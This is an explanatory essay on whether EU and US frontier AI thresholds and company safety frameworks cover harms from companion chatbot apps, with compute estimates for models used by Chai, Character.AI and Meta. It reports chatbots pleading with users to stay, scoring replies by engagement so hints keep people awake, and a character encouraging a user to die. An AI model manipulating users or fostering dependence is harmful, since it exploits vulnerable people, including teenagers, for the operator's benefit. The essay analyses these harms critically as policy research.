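# Do Frontier AI Thresholds Miss the Harms of Companion Apps?

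## What are frontier thresholds and companion apps?

A frontier threshold separates the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models from the rest, so that the companies building them bear the heaviest safety duties. Legislators usually set the threshold by the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and US rules have used 10²⁶. AI companies also set their own thresholds, based on what a model can do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Companion apps, such as Replika, Chai and Character.AI, are consumer products in which a chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. They often run on models well below the legal thresholds, and bereaved families and researchers have linked the apps to suicides, emotional dependence and manipulation. Whether the thresholds miss those harms depends partly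 on what they measure and partly on what a companion app adds to its underlying model.

### Training compute

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. To train one, a developer runs text through it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations this process takes. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. In their example, one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed.

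For many language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the work that each parameter causes for each token: about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) to make the prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

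6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

That is roughly 400 A100 chips at full speed for a week. The EU line of 10²⁵ is more than 130 times higher.

Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Another model in the guidelines has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, well above the figure for the model six times its size. A developer could also train a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens and use 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold. So a "below-threshold model", meaning one with less than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, may still be large and fluent.

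### Why regulators chose compute

Compute thresholds are attractive mainly because a developer can calculate C before the model exists. It settles N and D before training starts, so a regulator can ask for notice and testing in advance. Heim and Koessler add that the companies renting out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design, and that a compute threshold spares small firms because large training runs are expensive. On an optimistic assumption about chip prices, they estimate the computing cost at about $7 million for a 10²⁵ run and $70 million for a 10²⁶ run.

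Compute thresholds are useful only if compute is connected with danger. More compute reliably makes a model's predictions more accurate, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws. More accurate prediction tends to bring wider abilities, and a more able model can do more damage in the wrong hands. Each of these links is loose, which is why Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Better training methods also keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. And under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer who trains a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation) need not count the compute used to train the larger one, so the small model can be much more capable than its compute figure suggests.

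Heim and Koessler therefore want a compute threshold to work only as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination. A capability threshold can then distinguish among those models more precisely. It describes an ability, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, and requires particular safeguards once testers find that a model has it. Testing for an ability measures the danger more directly than counting operations does, but it is slower and more expensive, and experts can disagree about the result. More importantly for companion apps, both kinds of threshold measure a property of the model, and neither takes into account the user's age or how many hours a night the user spends talking to it.

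### From model to app

A model is only one part of an app. Heim and Koessler use "model" for the parameters and source code, and "system" for everything around them. In a chatbot app, the system includes the written instructions that give the model a name and a personality, a store of facts about the user that the software feeds back into each conversation, the filters, the notifications and the payment screens. A homework tutor and a simulated girlfriend from two different companies can run on the same model, and the compute figure is then the same for both. Often the app's maker did not train the model, so a duty on the model's developer may require nothing of the company that designed the relationship.

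App makers get their models in two main ways. Some send each message to a model that stays on its developer's computers, and pay for the replies. The developer can monitor the traffic, refuse certain requests or cut a customer off. Others use an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters for anyone to download, alter and run. The developer then has no practical way to recall the parameters or see what people do with them.

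Either way, the app's maker may be able to change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A few thousand affectionate conversations, for example, can make a neutral assistant act more like a devoted partner. According to Heim and Koessler, fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute of the original training run, and took about 14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. For the 3.8-billion-parameter model above, 1% would be four A100 chips running at full speed for a week. The EU's AI Act counts fine-tuning towards the compute total, but Heim and Koessler would leave it out because it is so small and developers repeat it so often. This disagreement hardly matters for companion apps, because retraining a model to flirt, or to plead with users who try to leave, adds very little to the total.

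### Companion apps and general assistants

*The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes AI companions as chatbots built for personalised and emotionally engaging conversation. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can hold that kind of conversation too. Companion apps differ from them in what the company sells and in what it builds around the model to sell it.

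In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) studied this surrounding layer in five popular apps that explicitly simulate relationships (Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky). They opened accounts, created characters, bought subscriptions, and then stayed away for 4 and for 25 hours to see what notifications would arrive. Replika gives the user a single animated companion in a room the user can decorate, and the companion keeps a "diary", which strengthens the impression that it goes on living while the app is closed. Nomi offers voice calls and group chats with several characters. Paradot gives each character a job, a city and a photo gallery, and has a separate "dating space". HiWaifu plays a full-screen advertisement each time the user opens a chat. Linky has slot-machine games and unprompted messages that appear to come from other people. Across the five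 apps, the researchers recorded 87 instances in which the interface misled users, or hid or delayed information they needed, to the company's benefit. A safety test of the underlying model would be unlikely to find any of these because they are features of the interface.

The number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025, according to counts cited by Rauh and colleagues. General assistants still have far more users than companion apps. OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in the Chinese news item *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (DoNews, 3 December 2026).

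Surveys in the United States show a similar gap. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 44% used ChatGPT, 24% used Gemini and 3% used Character.AI, the only companion app among the seven chatbots listed. One adult in ten used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five sought emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Even if every Character.AI user were among the tenth of adults who seek support from chatbots, about seven in ten of that group would be getting it elsewhere. Some may use Replika or a smaller app that Pew did not ask about. But because so many people use ChatGPT, a good part of this emotional use probably takes place on general assistants.

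Teenagers use companion apps more than adults do. Faverio and Sidoti (2025), in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 59% used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI. Character.AI use was twice as common in households with incomes under $75,000 (14%) as in richer households (7%), while ChatGPT use was more common in richer households. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, report that 12% of teenagers had received emotional support from a chatbot.

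A much larger figure often cited in this debate comes from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), which found that 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and 52% did so a few times a month or more. The survey also counted the use of ChatGPT or Claude "as companions", so the 72% cannot be read as the share who use companion apps. It is better evidence of how often teenagers treat chatbots of any kind as company. Common Sense Media's later survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, but only 5% of all the children would turn to a chatbot first for such a talk.

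### Two ways to miss a harm

A threshold rule can miss a harm because it does not cover the model or because it does not cover that type of harm. People tend to confuse these two problems, which need different remedies.

Suppose a small company downloads the 3.8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, fine-tunes it on romantic dialogue and sells it as a virtual girlfriend. The model took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, which is far below the EU threshold and also below 10²³ FLOP, the level above which the European Commission normally treats a language model as "general-purpose". The threshold duties therefore don't cover the model, whatever the app does to its users.

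Suppose a teenager confides suicidal thoughts, night after night, to a general assistant whose model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The developer is over every threshold and has duties to test the model and reduce its risks. But if those duties concern only weapons and cyberattacks, they don't cover this harm, and the developer can meet all of them without examining how the model responds to the teenager.

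Lowering the compute threshold would not help the teenager, whose assistant is already above it. It would also do little for the girlfriend app's users if the duties stayed the same, because the small company would only have to check whether its chatbot can help build a weapon. Adding emotional harm to the duties could help the teenager, but the girlfriend app would still fall below the threshold. To protect both, a threshold rule would need a lower threshold and duties that cover emotional harm. Judging by the usage figures, the teenager's case deserves at least as much attention as the girlfriend app, because far more people talk to general assistants than to companion apps.

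Either kind of miss is a serious fault only if no other rule covers the harm. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, argue that many risks come from how a company applies a model, and that these risks call for rules on the application, where a compute threshold will usually make no sense. Their examples are hiring, education and public services, but the argument also applies to simulated relationships. Negreiro and Anaç write that the EU has no law specific to companion apps, although parts of the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) and EU data protection law may apply.

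## Which models and which harms do frontier thresholds cover?

Of the main frontier rules, the European Union's have the lowest compute threshold and the widest description of harm. The AI Act's top class is the general-purpose AI model "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning it can match or outdo the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and it is then up to the provider (the company that put the model on the market) to argue otherwise.

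### The EU's two compute lines

Providers of language models above the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP must meet documentation and copyright requirements and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. They have no duty to study a model's effects on its users until the model passes 10²⁵ FLOP.

The lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP is a rule of thumb. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, point out that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also cite a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, which treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data. The model behind the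 hypothetical girlfriend app falls just short of the FLOP threshold, but it has 3.8 billion parameters, so a court might still call it general-purpose. The app's users would gain little from this, because the extra duties would be mostly paperwork.

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary law. It was considering this in February 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year. The figure was still 10²⁵ in the official text of 27 July 2026. A law amending the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force that day. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, but it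 did not change Article 51, which sets the threshold.

Any change is more likely to raise the threshold than lower it. In a statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models said they had written the code for about 5 to 15 providers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the class small.

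According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, providers in the top class must test their models, including with deliberate attempts to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body; and protect their models against theft and intrusion. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers only when those fail. The first test of enforcement, in October 2026,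 concerned incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

### When manipulation is a systemic risk

The definition of "systemic risk" in Article 3 of the Act determines what a provider has to look for. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products built on a model. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

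Most providers work out the details from a voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with Article 55, while other companies have to satisfy the Commission in some other way. Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

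The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs by "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It gives particular attention to long exchanges and to influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect.

Much of this fits a companion app. Conversations can run for months, the software stores personal facts about the user, and the user may not realise that a character's plea to stay a little longer helps to sell subscriptions. But the drafters seem to have been thinking mainly of propaganda and the deception of officials, since the consequences they mention are damage to democratic processes and to fundamental rights. A character that talks one lonely person out of going to bed does not target a large population, but a company whose app uses the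 same technique on five million people arguably does, and its decision to train the model for longer sessions could fairly be called "strategic". The code's wording permits this reading but does not require it.

Signatories must define risk tiers for harmful manipulation by what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. Dependence is harder to fit into such tiers than persuasive skill. Testers can compare how far different models shift people's opinions, but dependence develops over weeks and varies with the user and the app's design. A signatory could therefore place its model in a low tier for manipulation while many users struggle to stop talking to it.

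### Dependence as a risk to public mental health

Dependence fits more naturally in another part of the code. Besides the four fixed risks, signatories must compile their own list of risks that might be systemic, and "public mental health" is among the examples they have to consider. They then weigh each risk's characteristics and sources, several of which would favour including emotional dependence on a popular chatbot. The risk grows with the model's reach, suicide is irreversible, and signatories must consider how many people use products built on the model and how vulnerable the social environment is. However, dependence develops slowly, and the code gives more weight to risks that can outpace attempts to contain them.

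The greatest obstacle to treating dependence as a systemic risk is the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP makes users as dependent as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, dependence is not specific to the most advanced models, and the larger model's provider can argue that it need not treat dependence as systemic. Stronger evidence that small companion models harm people therefore weakens the case for making frontier developers assess the same harm.

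Experts read the rule differently. The Future of Life Institute's overview of chatbots used for therapy and emotional support concludes that providers of systemic-risk models may already have to address such risks during development. The code's chairs asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. The wording of the Act supports the chairs, but their own code lists public mental health, which would be pointless if no such risk could qualify. Until the Commission or a court settles the matter, each provider makes the first judgement about its own model and reports that judgement to the AI Office.

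Much of the relevant evidence will come from how people use a model after its release. Testing before release can show whether a model gives out suicide methods, but it can hardly show whether people will depend on the model six months later. The code requires signatories to keep monitoring a model after release, including as part of any chatbot they run. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office and the signatories met on 17 July 2026 to discuss how risk assessments could draw on information about real-world use.

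### When a provider must report a death

A single suicide can trigger a reporting duty under the EU code, even if nobody has classed suicide as a systemic risk. A signatory that learns that its model was involved in a death must send the AI Office a first report within 10 days. For serious harm to mental or physical health, the deadline is 15 days. The duty applies if the model led to the harm "directly or indirectly", or if the signatory suspects with reasonable likelihood that it did.

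The first report covers the victim, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. Until the matter is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution. The final report analyses the root cause, including the model's replies and the messages that produced them. Signatories must also look for incidents themselves, in sources such as police reports, news coverage and social media, and make it easy for users and app makers to report them.

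In the earlier example of a teenager who confides in a general assistant, the developer would have to report the teenager's death if it knew or reasonably suspected that its model had played a part. Reporting could also lead to wider changes, since signatories must consider serious incidents when they decide which risks are systemic and whether their safeguards are still adequate. Emotional dependence would count only once it had seriously harmed a person's health, so a user who talks to a character for five hours a night and sees less of friends would probably not appear in any report.

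For companion apps, much depends on how broadly "indirectly" is read. The Future of Life Institute considers the model provider responsible for reporting harm that can be attributed to the model rather than to the system built around it. The two are hard to separate in practice. For example, an app maker might instruct a model to play a jealous lover, and the model might then write messages in character that encourage a user to die. The code's wording seems broad enough to cover this case, but it binds only providers of models above the threshold. If the app runs on a model below the threshold, neither the app maker nor the model provider has this reporting duty.

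### Designation below the line

The Commission can move a model into the top class even when its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. It may act on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, and it must find that the model has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, contains the criteria:

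- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or a stand-in such as cost or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on tests of ability, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
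- the number of registered end-users

Because it considers user numbers, the annex is the only part of the EU's threshold rules that could apply to a small model with a very large audience. If a companion app had 20 million registered users and a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the European Commission could argue that the model matches a frontier model in impact, though not in abilities. But *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so a large audience alone might not be enough. The annex also gives no figure for end-users. Its only firm number is for business customers, and a company selling subscriptions to individuals may have few or none.

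Designation would raise two further problems. First, it would place the duties on the model's provider, so if the app used another company's open-weight model, that company would be responsible for a relationship between user and app that it had not designed. Second, the duties would still concern systemic risks, which the Act ties to high-impact capabilities, and a model designated because of its audience might have no such risks.

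Qureshi and colleagues studied the same route for ESM3, a protein-design model that they say was trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP. They concluded that designation was the easiest short-term way to regulate it, but that the Commission would first have to treat it as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines count only models that generate language as general-purpose. A companion model generates language, so this requirement would not exclude it.

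*Article 52* obliges the European Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had designated any model below 10²⁵ FLOP, including any used in companion apps. The February note gave work on systemic-risk criteria a lower priority than the compute threshold, which suggests that the Commission was in no hurry to designate such models.

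### Companies that fine-tune

An app maker could in theory become a provider by altering someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the Commission's test, the alteration must use more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the app maker cannot know or estimate that figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose one.

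Suppose that a company fine-tunes the 3.8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 romantic conversations of 2,000 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in all. By the formula for training compute, this takes

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁷) ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

One A100 chip at full speed would finish the retraining in about 24 minutes. A third of the original training compute is 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, about 55,000 times what the retraining uses. The companion company would need more than a trillion tokens of dialogue to reach that amount. Even the largest fine-tuning run that Heim and Koessler reported for a language model used well under a third of the original training compute. The company can therefore retrain the model without taking on any of a provider's duties, though other parts of the AI Act may still apply to the app.

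### US rules and catastrophic risk

The 10²⁶ figure entered US policy with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies training a model above that level had to tell the federal government about their plans, how they protected the model's parameters and their safety test results. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order described the dangerous abilities as helping with weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. It did not require companies to report harm to individual users. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

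California then wrote the figure into state law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The revenue condition alone would probably exclude most specialist companion companies from these duties.

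SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, without meaningful human oversight
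- escaped the control of its developer or user

One user's suicide falls far below this threshold. Two hundred suicides among an assistant's users over three years would also fall below it, unless a court treated them as one incident. Even then, the model's conduct would have to match the list. Encouraging suicide is a crime in California, but a separate offence from murder. Emotional dependence usually causes neither death nor property damage, and no amount of it would meet the definition.

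SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. A single death can qualify, but only if it results from theft of or tampering with the model's parameters, or from a loss of control over the model. People in the field normally use "loss of control" for a model that escapes human direction, so a lawyer would have to stretch the phrase to argue that a developer has lost control of an assistant that ignores its safety training and encourages a suicide. California deals with companion chatbots in a separate law.

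New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first approved a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later amendments brought the text closer to California's, and it now defines a frontier model and a catastrophic risk in much the same way. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

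Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and follows the same pattern. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could expose a company that neglected its own safety framework, but would not have to look at harms the framework leaves out.

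At the federal level, President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. An executive order issued that day directed federal agencies to call AI in general "Super Intelligence" but left its legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The Accord is voluntary and applies to companies that sign it. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. None of the six is a specialist companion company. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and will probably determine whether auditors examine emotional harm.

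### Company frameworks

The largest developers disagree about whether to set a capability threshold for manipulation. Google DeepMind added one in September 2025, in the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches the threshold when someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in "high stakes contexts", and this could reasonably result in harm "at severe scale". The company must then assess the danger and add safeguards before releasing the model.

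This threshold comes closer to covering companion apps than anything in the US state laws, because it concerns influence that builds up over a series of exchanges. It still leaves out most of the harm that families and researchers describe. The definition is about misuse, which suggests someone who sets out to manipulate others, but a user can become dependent on a chatbot even when nobody meant to misuse it. One suicide would not count as harm at a severe scale, though emotional dependence among millions of people might, if the company regarded loneliness or a mental health crisis as a high-stakes context.

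OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*. The first version, in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The April 2025 version tracks only biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

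The 2025 version also lists the criteria a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it. The harm has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suicide is impossible to remedy, but a company would need evidence of thousands of cases to call the risk severe. Dependence is gradual and often reversible, so it would usually fail the last criterion.

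OpenAI continued to work on emotional harm after the removal. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. These tests serve a teenager with suicidal thoughts far better than a persuasion threshold would. But OpenAI can change them more easily than a threshold, because they are product policy and no capability threshold requires them.

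Anthropic considered a persuasion threshold and decided against it. The 2024 and 2025 versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* set thresholds for help with weapons and for automating AI research. The policy acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but said that this ability was not yet understood well enough to include in the company's commitments.

The EU code partly overrides these choices. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, so each must assess harmful manipulation for its most advanced models in Europe, whatever its own framework contains. One developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) follows the code closely. Its four primary risks are cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show by other means that it meets Article 55.

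### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What triggers it | Harm it addresses | One user's suicide | A pattern of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Systemic risk, including harmful manipulation | Report within 10 days if the model was involved | Only if systemic, or if it seriously harms a person's health |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | No | No |
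| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties above $500 million revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion damage, in one incident | Only after loss of control or tampering | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk | Unlikely | No |
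| White House Accord | A company's signature | Standards due by 31 January 2027 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Ability to manipulate in high-stakes contexts, among others | Harm at severe scale | No | Possibly, at severe scale |
| OpenAI (2025) | Biological and chemical, cyber or self-improvement ability | Thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No | No |
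| Anthropic (2024–2025) | Ability to help with weapons or automate AI research | Catastrophic harm | No | No |

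## What models do companion apps run, and how are they tuned?

Most of the companion models whose size is public took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and some took hundreds of times less. The gap has narrowed since 2023, as open-weight models have grown and app makers have moved to larger ones. But the companies owe much of their growth in use to scoring replies by whether users keep talking, which takes very little compute.

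### From 6 billion parameters to 235 billion

Chai, an app on which people create characters and talk to them, has the best-documented history. In early 2023 it ran a version of GPT-J, an open-weight model with about 6 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI had trained GPT-J on about 402 billion tokens, so its training compute was

6 × (6.05 × 10⁹) × (4.02 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²² FLOP

That is nearly 700 times below the EU threshold of 10²⁵, and also below the lower one of 10²³.

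According to the timeline on Chai's website, the company moved to a 13-billion-parameter model in April 2023 and to ten 24-billion-parameter models in October 2024. The timeline doesn't give training token counts, but these models are very unlikely to have come near 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. A 24-billion-parameter model would need about 69 trillion training tokens to reach that level, nearly twice what Alibaba used for its Qwen3 models in 2025.

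In December 2025 Chai added two models that it labels "235B A22B". The label describes a mixture-of-experts model, which has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them for any one token. Only the active parameters count in the compute formula, because the others do no work on that token. Chai does not name the model, but the label matches Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B-A22B, which had 36 trillion training tokens. If that is the model, the figure is

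6 × (22 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or just under half the EU threshold. The compute behind Chai's characters would then have grown more than 300-fold in under three years without crossing the line.

Chai uses computing power on the scale of the EU and US thresholds, but it built its cluster to generate replies, and the thresholds count only the operations used in training. Chai says its chips can perform more than 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At full speed, they would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 83 days.

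### Character.AI, Meta and the undisclosed models

Character.AI began by training its own models. *Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025) describes three, with 13, 34 and 110 billion parameters, each using all its parameters for every token. The two smaller models are almost certainly below the EU threshold. The largest would cross it at about 15 trillion training tokens, roughly what Meta used for its Llama 3.1 models in 2024. Without a token count, nobody outside the company can tell whether it did.

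In August 2024, Character.AI said it would use other companies' models more and put more of its own effort into the later stages of training, according to a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. In 2025 its new CEO, Karandeep Anand, told *Wired* that the company had given up its founders' goal of building general intelligence. Futurism reported that it now relied more than ever on open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Llama. Both families include models above and below the EU threshold, so we can't tell from the names alone whether the models Character.AI uses exceed it.

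Meta offers AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and it has published more about them than most specialist companies have about theirs. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the characters run on a tuned 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Meta also tuned 405-billion-parameter versions, but used them only to help write training examples for the smaller model.

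| Model | Companion use | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Chai, 2023 | 6 billion | 0.4 trillion | 1.5 × 10²² FLOP | Nearly 700 times below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Character.AI has built tools to fine-tune it | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | A third |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Probably Chai, from December 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Just under half |
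| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta's AI characters | 70 billion | About 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Just under two thirds |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, for training examples only | 405 billion | About 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | More than three times above |

So even a company with a model well above the threshold chose to run its characters on one below it. Nie and colleagues give efficiency as the reason. Each reply costs more when a model has more active parameters, and a companion app has to produce an enormous number of replies, many of them for people who pay nothing. Speed matters too. When Chai's researchers delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. A bigger model may write better replies, but if it is also slower, the app loses some of the benefit.

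The makers of Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky appear not to have published the parameter and token counts needed to estimate training compute. Rauh and colleagues, who used all five apps in late 2025, judged their text and images to be far from the state of the art. That suggests modest models, though a company can also get poor results from a good model by cutting costs elsewhere. A regulator applying a compute threshold to these apps would first have to ask which models they run.

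### Turning user behaviour into a score

Engagement optimisation means training a chatbot, or selecting its replies, so that users talk for longer and return more often. Researchers at Chai described an early version in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). They first fine-tuned GPT-J on novels and other literature, because they had found that ordinary conversation data made the replies bland.

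They then needed a way to tell engaging replies from dull ones. Paying people to rate tens of thousands of replies would have been slow and expensive, so they took labels from what users did:

- Continuation: did the user write back? If someone received 20 replies and then left, the first 19 counted as engaging and the last did not. In a stricter version, the last two did not.
- Regeneration: did the user press the button that asks for a different reply? If so, the reply counted as a failure.
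- Rating: how many stars, from one to four, did the user give? The app asked for a rating on about 5% of replies.

With these labels the researchers trained a second, much smaller model, called a reward model. Its input is the recent conversation and a possible reply, and its output is a probability:

R(reply) = P(the reply is engaging, given the conversation so far)

The researchers mostly used GPT-2, an older language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. In one test they trained that version on 12 million labelled examples of up to 256 tokens each. By the usual formula, one pass through that data takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about two hours on a single A100 chip at full speed.

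The last step is best-of-N selection. Each time the user writes, the chat model generates several replies (usually four, in Chai's tests), the reward model scores them, and the app shows only the one with the highest score. Selection does not change the chat model's parameters, so its training compute stays the same. A safety test of the chat model alone would leave out this step, which decides what the user sees.

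Continuation labels usually count a polite good night as a failure, even if the user went to bed happy, because it tends to be the last message in a conversation. Suppose a user writes that it is getting late, and the four possible replies include a plain "sleep well" and a hint at a secret. The user is more likely to answer the hint. After enough examples like this, the reward model would probably score such hints higher, even if nobody at the company meant to keep people up.

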